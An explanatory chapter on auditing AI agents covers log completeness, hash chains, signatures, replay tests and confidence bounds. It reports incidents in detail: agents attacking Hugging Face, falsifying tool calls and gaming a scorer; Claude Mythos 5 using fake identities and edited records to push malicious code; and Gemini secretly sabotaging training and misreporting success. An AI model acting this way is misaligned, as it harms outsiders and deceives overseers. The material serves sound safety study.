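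What an agent wrote is much stronger evidence of its intent than what it left out. The $340 refund was paid through a route that skipped the approval check. If the agent had written "a supervisor must approve this, but that will take too long" just before choosing that route, an investigator could conclude that it had recognised the rule and acted against it. The two records together would be stronger evidence than either alone, because the choice of route supports the written reason.

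If the agent had written "the manager has already approved this" in its reasoning, the customer's email probably misled it, and the investigator could test this by replaying the run without the customer's claim. If the reasoning didn't mention approval, the agent might still have remembered the rule, since models sometimes omit what influenced them. The investigator then couldn't determine the agent's intent from the record, but the missing approval would still be a violation.

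### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a shared place to leave messages. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of what the agents did. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had three main sources.

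| Evidence | What it helped establish | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files | About 1,200 agents took part; how they divided the work and when the attack grew | Some messages were sent elsewhere; agents might have altered entries before OpenAI made the copy |
| About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning | Why agents joined and whether they recognised that the attack was out of scope | Most transcripts lacked some activity, and about 7% contained falsified tool calls |
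| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | How OpenAI had selected the data | METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself |

METR first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't show what share of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything. Of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

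METR also used the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked the method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

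The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the limits of their task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the program that would score their work. METR had an AI model assign these motives and didn't have time to check them in detail. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

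The agents sometimes reasoned sincerely from false beliefs. Many believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer, and they put much of their effort into trying to deceive it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check. The reasoning is good evidence of the beliefs the agents acted on, but an investigator needed information from OpenAI to learn how the scoring worked.

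That belief also gave agents a motive to falsify the record. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which the recorded tool call or its result was fake. All were small, obvious tests, and in one the agent noted in its reasoning that the output was false. METR found no subtler cases but couldn't rule them out, since a successful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript.

The largest uncertainty came from METR's heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). One of these agents initially left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it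 used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

Even a correct reading depended on the criteria used. Under strict criteria, about 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

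OpenAI set the period for the investigation, agreed its questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what the agents did after 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's own reconstruction. OpenAI asked advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not check that report's claims.

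METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR thinks this made agents more likely to cheat. METR couldn't test that explanation by giving the same agents tasks they could solve, because OpenAI had taken the model behind about 95% of them out of use.

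## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

METR could check OpenAI's transcripts for gaps because it had a copy of the message board to compare them with. An assessor of the refund agent may have only the shop's own log, and would then have to judge whether the log covers everything that matters and whether anyone has changed it.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues say an audit has to establish the action in question, its context, whether it complied with the rule, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. From these they derive five conditions that the record must meet, one for each.

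| Condition | Measures | Example of failure in the refund log |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action | It shows a refund but not the amount |
| Coverage of the whole run | Share of the run's stages that appear; total length of the missing stages | It omits a refund that the supervisor refused |
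| Checkable policy | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation until the record reveals it | It has no field for approvals |
| Attributable responsibility | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started the task; average length of the chain recovered | It names the tool that paid but not who requested the payment |
| Intact evidence | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record | An engineer can edit entries without leaving a sign |

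The two measures in the first row are action coverage and record fidelity. Suppose a refund run has five relevant actions: the order lookup, the refund request, the approval, the payment and the draft reply. Reconstructing each action requires four fields: its name, its details, its result and who or what performed it.

One log has an entry for all five actions but keeps only their names. Its coverage is 5/5, or 100%, and its fidelity is 1/4, or 25%. An assessor would know that the agent paid a refund but not how much. Another log has full entries for only the lookup and the payment. Its coverage is 2/5, or 40%, and its fidelity is 100%, because the average includes only recorded actions. The assessor would know the amount but not whether anybody approved it. Neither figure is very informative without the other, and a developer could even raise a log's fidelity by deleting its least detailed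 entries.

A log can describe every completed action well and still mislead if it omits failed attempts. Suppose the agent requested a $340 refund, the supervisor refused, and the agent then issued two refunds of $170. If the log omits the refusal, it shows only two ordinary refunds below the limit. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their measure. If a log contains no approval stage, the assessor can't tell whether the run had no approval or nobody recorded it. They suggest that the software could mark the start and end of each stage.

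Under the framework, a run is auditable if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds chosen for the deployment, but Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing them. They also have not yet measured all five conditions on one deployed system. The framework covers only rules that a program could check, such as the approval limit, and not a rule that the agent must treat customers fairly. For now, it is most useful as a list of questions to ask an operator.

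### How one missing field can leave a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues also prove that if checking such a rule requires a field that is missing from every entry that could supply it, the rule cannot be decided from the record, however many events the log contains. This follows because the assessor can collect only fields that some entry contains.

Suppose the shop's rule says that the person who approves a large refund must be a supervisor. In run 26114, the approval line named m.ortiz. Without the name, it would read:

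```text
10:06:41  approval   "approve" pressed, amount shown $260
```

The entry shows that an account approved the right amount before the payment, but that account could have belonged to a supervisor, a trainee or a test program. More entries about order lookups wouldn't show which, but a field naming the approver would. The name could also come from a different entry, such as a login event linked to the approval, in which case the proposition wouldn't apply.

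The proposition relies on a strict definition, under which every required field is necessary in every case. The shop could still decide some cases without the approver's name. A $40 refund needs no approval, so the name is irrelevant. If the log is complete, a $340 refund with no approval entry breaks the rule no matter who was on duty. The missing name matters only for large refunds that somebody approved, which are the ones that look compliant.

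An assessor can find this problem before the agent handles any email by listing the fields each rule needs and checking whether the log's format includes them.

### Append-only logs, hash chains and signatures

The scale for whether evidence is intact has four levels. An ordinary database table is at level 0, because an administrator can change an entry without leaving a trace. An append-only log is at level 1, because it accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. However, it provides no way to check that an entry still has its original wording, so it is only as reliable as the people who control its storage.

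A hash chain, at level 2, makes changes detectable. It uses the same kind of fingerprint as the configuration snapshot. Here are three entries from the refund log, with the fingerprints shortened:

```text
entry 1  issue_refund requested, $260   previous 0000   fingerprint 8c1f
entry 2  m.ortiz approved $260          previous 8c1f   fingerprint 27d0
entry 3  payment request 5f20 sent      previous 27d0   fingerprint b94e
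```

The logging program joins a fixed starting value, here 0000, to the text of entry 1 and computes the fingerprint of the result. For each later entry, it joins the previous fingerprint to the new text and does the same. In symbols, hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and ‖ means "joined to".

If someone later changes the amount in entry 2 to $26, its fingerprint will no longer be 27d0, and the mismatch will reveal the edit. But a forger who controls the whole log could recompute that fingerprint and every later one, and the altered chain would verify. The chain protects against this only if someone outside the forger's control holds a copy of a later fingerprint.

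Signatures, at level 3, make this kind of rewriting harder. The logging program signs entries with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. A forger without the private key can't produce valid signatures for altered entries, but a member of staff who has it can, so an assessor should ask who holds the key.

These protections apply only once the shop adds them. If it signs last year's log today, the signature can't show that the log was intact yesterday. A signature also doesn't make an entry true. If m.ortiz had left the account logged in and a colleague had pressed "approve", the log would have a valid signature but name the wrong person. The record is also weaker evidence if the agent can influence it.

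### Events that never reached the log

A chain that has lost its newest entries still verifies, because all the remaining links match. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, illustrates this with a $450 refund. A control program allows the refund and the agent pays it, but the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the chain passes every check, but an auditor can find no record of who authorised the refund.

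Shaw tested a way to prevent this using Oathpost, a program that allows or refuses each tool call. Oathpost saves each decision to disk before returning it. If it can't save the decision, it returns nothing, and the agent's software can then block the call. While sending requests, Shaw introduced 13 kinds of fault by crashing, freezing or slowing components or filling their storage, then compared every request with the log. Across 70 runs, including five without a fault, Oathpost returned 125,112 decisions, all of which were in the log.

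Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before it reached the disk, and repeated the crash five times. Seven decisions that Oathpost had already returned disappeared, at least one in each run, but every chain still passed verification.

An assessor should ask whether the system saves each log entry before or after the action it records, and compare the log with a record kept outside the system. If the payment company lists 214 refunds for June and the shop's log has 212, two are missing from the log, even if its hash chain is intact.

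Shaw built the system and ran all the tests on one laptop, but did not test a power failure or a dishonest administrator. Oathpost periodically signs a summary of its log, but at times several hundred of the newest entries had no signed summary yet, so an administrator could have removed them unnoticed. Shaw also assumed that every call goes through Oathpost, but a refund sent by a forgotten route would leave no entry.

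The faults also produced the opposite error, in which the log contained decisions that the requesting software did not receive in time. In 287 cases it got no answer, and 4,548 answers came after the two-second deadline in Oathpost's client software. An agent set to stop if no answer arrives in time would not have acted on any of these decisions. A "refund allowed" entry is therefore not evidence that the shop paid a refund.

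By default, if Oathpost doesn't respond, the call goes ahead and the client software records that the call ran without a decision. The stronger guarantee applies only if the operator changes that setting. In a separate test with the cache switched off, 65 calls that went ahead this way appeared twice in the record, once with a decision and once as having run without one.

### The cost of recording an action first

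The 8.3-millisecond median delay that Nian and colleagues cite comes from a trial by Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*. Their program intercepts a tool call, extracts the text from its arguments, scans it for 22 attack patterns and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It signs a record of each decision and adds it to a hash chain.

The trial timed 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 for 99%. Yuan and colleagues say the timing covers the extraction, the message to the checking program and back, the scan and the rules. They don't mention signing or saving the record, so a signed log may add more than 8.3 milliseconds. That figure also excludes the wait for a human decision, which can last up to five minutes. Yuan and Zhao also worked on *Auditable Agents*,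 so the figure isn't independent support for that paper's argument.

In separate tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries that resembled an attack. AEGIS neither checks nor records calls that bypass its client software.

Shaw measured the saving step directly. At 20 decisions a second, adding an entry and saving it to disk took an average of 12.9 milliseconds, or 45% of the server's time for each decision. The two systems ran on different machines and did different work, so their figures can't be compared in detail. But both delays are short compared with the second or more that a language model usually takes to respond.

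The number of actions per second is the tighter constraint, because entries in one chain have to wait for each other. Across five repetitions, Oathpost could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while answering 99% of requests within half a second. A slow database connection, which added a tenth of a second to each exchange, cut the rate to about one decision a second. The refund shop would be unlikely to reach the normal limit, but a company with thousands of agents might need several chains.

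### What an assessor can recover without logs

Text often outlasts the log of how it was produced, such as when an employee pastes an agent's answer into a report. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to identify which agent wrote each part of a text.

The method hides a statistical mark in the wording. A model scores every possible token before choosing one, and the method shifts these scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key and the preceding words. An auditor with all the keys then moves a 64-token window along the text and measures how closely it matches each agent's pattern. The auditor places a boundary where these measurements indicate that a different agent has taken over.

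The main test used groups of four, five or six agents in three arrangements. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 74% to 84% for two other marking schemes and at most 32% for two language models that had only the text.

A second test gave much lower figures, but its task was harder: identifying which agent was to blame for a failure. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, named the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases when the marked transcripts still contained the agents' names. After the researchers removed the names, it was right in 22% to 24% of cases with the marks and in 0% to 4% without them. The marks therefore restored some of the lost information, but an assessor relying on the result would still blame the wrong agent about three times in four.

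Ordinary editing weakens the marks moderately. Replacing personal details with placeholders made little difference in most settings, while translating the text into Chinese and back caused a drop of between five and six percentage points. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text caused about the same drop. The method requires every agent to add its mark when it writes. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove or forge marks.

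Even a perfect result would identify only the author of some text. It couldn't show whether the $260 refund went through, who approved it or what the order lookup returned. The agent's reply, "We have refunded your $260", is also shorter than 16 tokens, the smallest window the researchers tested. Nian and colleagues note in *Auditable Agents* that no later analysis can restore a field that every entry omitted and left no trace elsewhere. For a refund, the payment company's records and the customer's copy of the email would be more useful than marks in the text.

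### Retention, privacy and redaction

Operators also delete logs deliberately, to save money or to protect the people named in them. According to Shaw, the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an agent with memory. The note exempting customer 8841 from approval was created on 11 March. If the shop keeps its logs for 180 days and the agent acts on the note in October, the log of the run that created the note will already have been deleted.

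When the shop deletes old entries from a hash chain, it should keep the fingerprint of the last one deleted, because an assessor needs it to verify the oldest remaining entry.

A full log of refunds contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. Data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR require companies to limit the personal data they hold, which conflicts with keeping every detail for an audit. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, restricting access, redacting entries and using cryptographic commitments. They have not established which of these would preserve enough detail for an audit.

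A commitment lets the shop prove later what a text contained without keeping the text in the log. The shop could store the customer's email separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. If the shop deleted the email, an assessor could still verify the chain and, if the customer produced a copy, confirm that it was the same email. Short contents, such as a refund amount, need a random value mixed in, because otherwise someone could discover the amount by computing the fingerprint of every likely sum.

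Redaction can also make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed. If the shop removes the approver's name to protect that employee, an assessor can no longer check that a supervisor approved the refund. Replacing the name with a role and a code, such as "supervisor 14", would protect the employee and still let the assessor check the approval, as long as the shop could show how it had assigned the roles.

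### Draft standards for agent audit records

These records have no agreed format yet, but several proposals appeared in 2026 as Internet-Drafts. These are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Each draft expires after six months unless someone replaces or updates it.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep separate records, linked by shared identifiers. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, after the user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's. With three linked sets of records, the user could find out which agent had departed from the request. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the store of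 records to be logically separate from the agent, because an agent's own account can't give a third party proof that nobody could later deny. They allow agents to run their own stores, but acknowledge that this requires more trust in whoever operates the agent.

Other drafts deal with narrower parts of the problem:

- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, specifies the entries themselves, with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and the level of trust. A hash chain links the entries, and signatures are optional.
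- Another IETF draft defines signed records of whole conversations, including tool calls and reasoning traces.
- Under *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs each entry, so the agent doesn't hold the signing key.
- *Decision Records* (2026) concerns permissions. Most logging software creates an entry only when an action happens, so a permission that the agent never used leaves no entry.

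The drafts differ on what should happen when logging fails. According to Shaw, the latest version of Sharif's draft requires an entry before any refused or high-risk action, while another draft says that software which only observes an agent should generally let the action continue. Shaw also quotes a draft stating that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

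None of these documents is a standard. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft and Sharif's draft are individual submissions, which the IETF has not adopted. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* requested a session on the subject, but according to Shaw there was still no working group in late November 2026. The texts are also changing quickly. Sharif's draft went from version 00 in March to version 11 in November, so an operator's claim to follow it means little without the version number.

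## Test runs and replays

Even a complete and unaltered log covers only the situations that arose. Suppose the shop's log shows that the agent often paid large refunds without approval when the customer claimed that a manager had agreed. The claim may have misled the agent, but customers who make it may also send longer emails or ask for larger sums, and the log alone isn't enough to tell which of these led to the unapproved refunds.

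A controlled run can show whether the claim caused the agent to skip approval, because the assessor chooses the situation and can change one thing at a time. The assessor could take 12 of those emails, delete the claim from a copy of each, and replay both versions with the same model, prompt, memory and tool results. A model's output varies from run to run, so each version needs many repetitions. If the agent skipped approval in 180 of 300 runs with the claim and in 6 of 300 without it, the claim is very probably the cause.

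The replays should go through the payment company's test environment. They also need the original model, which METR lacked for most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Minimum requirements for a demonstration

Naik and colleagues propose AgentStripes, a scheme with rules for when an assessor may treat a safety behaviour as demonstrated. The rules include five repetitions, at least twenty held-out injection cases and at least ten injected tool failures.

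Held-out cases are ones the developer did not use while building the agent. If the shop had tuned its email filter on twenty hostile emails, passing those twenty would show little about how the filter handles a new one. To inject a tool failure, the tester makes a tool time out or return an error, as the payment service did in run 26114, and watches what the agent does next. Such failures may be rare in ordinary use, so waiting for ten of them could take months.

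Running the agent five times on one hostile email shows how consistently it handles that email, while testing it on twenty different ones shows more about how it handles hostile emails in general.

### What a clean result can show

If an agent mishandles 10% of cases, it has a 90% chance of passing one run, so five independent runs have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing the fault.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no run fails. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

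| Clean runs | Chance that an agent with a 10% failure rate passes them all | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | Under 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% |

The exact bound for 30 clean runs is 9.5%. Yang, He and Zhou's method gives 11.6% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

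An agent could therefore pass all twenty injection cases and all ten tool failures and still follow one hostile email in seven, or mishandle one tool failure in four. The minimums are enough to expose an agent with no working safeguard, but not to show that failures are rare. The shop would need 299 clean runs to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of large refunds go out without approval.

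Even then, the bound applies to the deployed agent only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Runs on polite emails about coffee machines don't show how the agent handles angry emails about lost parcels. Attackers make a close match harder to achieve, because they look for the email most likely to work, and a random sample may not contain it. The tested model, prompt, tools and memory also have to match those in use.

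The runs have to be independent, so 300 runs on one email can't replace runs on 300 different emails. The assessor also has to report every run. An agent with a 10% failure rate has a 12% chance of passing any batch of 20, so a team that keeps repeating the batch will eventually pass. If the method of detecting failures catches only 55% of them, as one model judge did in Dubey's study, the upper bound on the failure rate after 100 runs with no detected failures rises from 3% to about 5.5%. The agent also has to behave in the test as it would in use, which is the hardest condition to check.

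### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven models could break into two simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, all with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off.

In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

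In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

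AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also acted this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but a standard confidence interval around that figure would be misleading because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. The faulty prompts and missing filters also make the figure a poor guide to how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

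### Replaying the attack

At first, AISI could not tell what Mythos 5 believed about its targets. In its reasoning, the model called GitHub "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, yet it appeared to treat the developers as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run to find out whether that belief explained the attack.

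A long run can exceed what a model can take in, so the model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. They replaced words such as "persona" that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet.

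Mythos 5 continued the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the results of the model's tool calls, so its actions couldn't reach anyone. The researchers ran 25 samples with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16 clarifications. Separately, they stopped the model at the same point and asked it direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

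With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 samples, which implies a rate of at least 89% in that situation, by the same calculation as for clean runs. The count includes samples in which the model only prepared an attack.

When the researchers added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 samples, down from all 25. Any attack after such an instruction is worrying, but the explicit prohibition had a large effect, whereas facts about the target had no measurable effect. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would often put a prohibition in the system prompt or the user's request, where it might be even more effective.

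The answers to the direct questions make it unlikely that Mythos 5 had missed the clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to continue the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking otherwise. It treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was bait, although many human developers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation.

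The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad reason, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer bad reasons, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. In the samples with 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 also became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated the longer it worked.

Training may instead have taught the model to judge an act correctly when asked, but not to apply that judgement during a long task. A direct question also draws attention to the harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking samples contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. AISI does not know enough about Anthropic's training to choose between these explanations.

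Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the wording of the question.

### The wider test and Anthropic's assessment

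To check whether the behaviour was limited to one run, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
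| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The two zeros came from different reasoning. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it considered the attack harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. If the 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were independent, they would give an upper bound of 1% on its attack rate, but they are three runs on each of 100 scenarios. If runs on the same scenario tend to end the same way, the bound is closer to 3%. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the input length limit before using all their turns.

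Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also examines the July incident and gives the same basic facts, including the nine runs, the deliberate internet access and the disabled safeguards. The two organisations shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate investigations would provide. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

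In August, before either analysis was complete, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and three others to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI later gave a similar explanation. Unlike AISI, Anthropic knows how the model was trained, but it also has a commercial interest in how the incident is explained. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

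According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models attacked less because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. AISI says its results can't separate the two explanations, because the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested.

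### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Researchers can search a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, ask it afterwards what the task was for, or measure its internal activity. These methods can give very different results.

| Method | What counts as awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning in AISI's 100 scenarios | The model considers that it may be in a test of its conduct | Mythos 5: 2% of runs |
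| Asking afterwards about the same scenarios | The model identifies such a test as at least part of the purpose | Mythos 5: 45% of answers |
| Measuring internal activity in Anthropic's audits | Awareness of a test is linked to a choice the model made | Mythos 5.2: 43% of transcripts |

The gap between 2% and 45% may mean that the reasoning omits suspicions the model has. But asking about the purpose of a task could also create suspicion.

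*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the third method. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects evaluation awareness to something the model did. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

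AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. The 43% figure comes from a different test with a different definition, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among the limitations of its risk assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

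A model may also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated. The two suspicions could distort a test in opposite directions, because a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may do things it wouldn't do to real people, while one that thinks it is being judged may behave unusually well.

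Models also make the opposite mistake, taking real situations for simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic showed simulation awareness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

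### Whether awareness changes behaviour

AISI's comparison of newer and older Claude models suggests that awareness reduces attacks, but those models also differ in their training. Comparing runs of a single model avoids that problem.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, includes a small comparison of this kind. In one of its simulated workplaces, an AI company is about to carry out an experiment that the agent has objected to. As the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. The difference is 8 percentage points, but with so few runs the true effect could be large in either direction. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the runs where it didn't mention one.

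Anthropic's 43% figure is also inconclusive. It is the share of transcripts in which awareness influenced a choice, but cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Replays could provide better evidence. Suppose the shop's test emails all come from "Test Customer" and ask for round sums. An assessor could run the same requests with realistic names and amounts. If unapproved refunds rose from 1 in 300 runs to 12 in 300, the original tests had probably made the agent look safer than it was. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that unrealistic tool results can also reveal a test, so the practice payment service should return the same kinds of message as the real one.

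### The dispute over predicting conduct in use

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, March 2026) criticises common safety tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. One such test asks a model acting as a babysitter to choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. A good answer reveals little about how an agent would handle a risk it had to notice for itself.

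Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object that these tests lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure the property they are meant to measure. An assessor who uses a model's answers to predict an agent's conduct has to assume that the answers match the model's actions once a scaffold gives it tools, and that its behaviour in one situation carries over to others. The first assumption is doubtful because an agent receives a long stream of messages and files instead of a short description, can take many more actions, and has to respond to their results. Its internal processing may also differ. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question remains open.

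AISI's replays support them on the first assumption. Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the attack and attacked anyway, so an assessor who relied on its answers would have made the wrong prediction. If the shop asks its agent whether it would pay a $340 refund without approval, a "no" is similarly weak evidence that it wouldn't.

Simulated deployments avoid much of this problem because the agent has tools and can act. Lynch et al. gave agents simulated files, messages and coworkers, and ran each model 20 times in a fixed scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its runs. In one, it replaced the training data with zeros, reported that training had succeeded, and admitted the change only after the project lead asked detailed questions. Ten of the other eleven models never secretly sabotaged the experiment, although many interfered openly.

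But the second assumption remains a problem. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors by leaving a $35,000 payment to himself out of a reply about their payout. It later refused to falsify the board's minutes. In another run of the same scenario, it refused to send the investors the misleading payout figure. An assessor who had run the scenario only once could have concluded either that the model would help mislead investors or that it would refuse.

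Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to particular models, so a low rate may mean only that they hadn't found the version that would trigger the behaviour. They don't present their rates as forecasts, but argue that the cases are early warnings of failures developers should look for. That more limited claim is well supported, since one documented failure shows that a model can behave this way.

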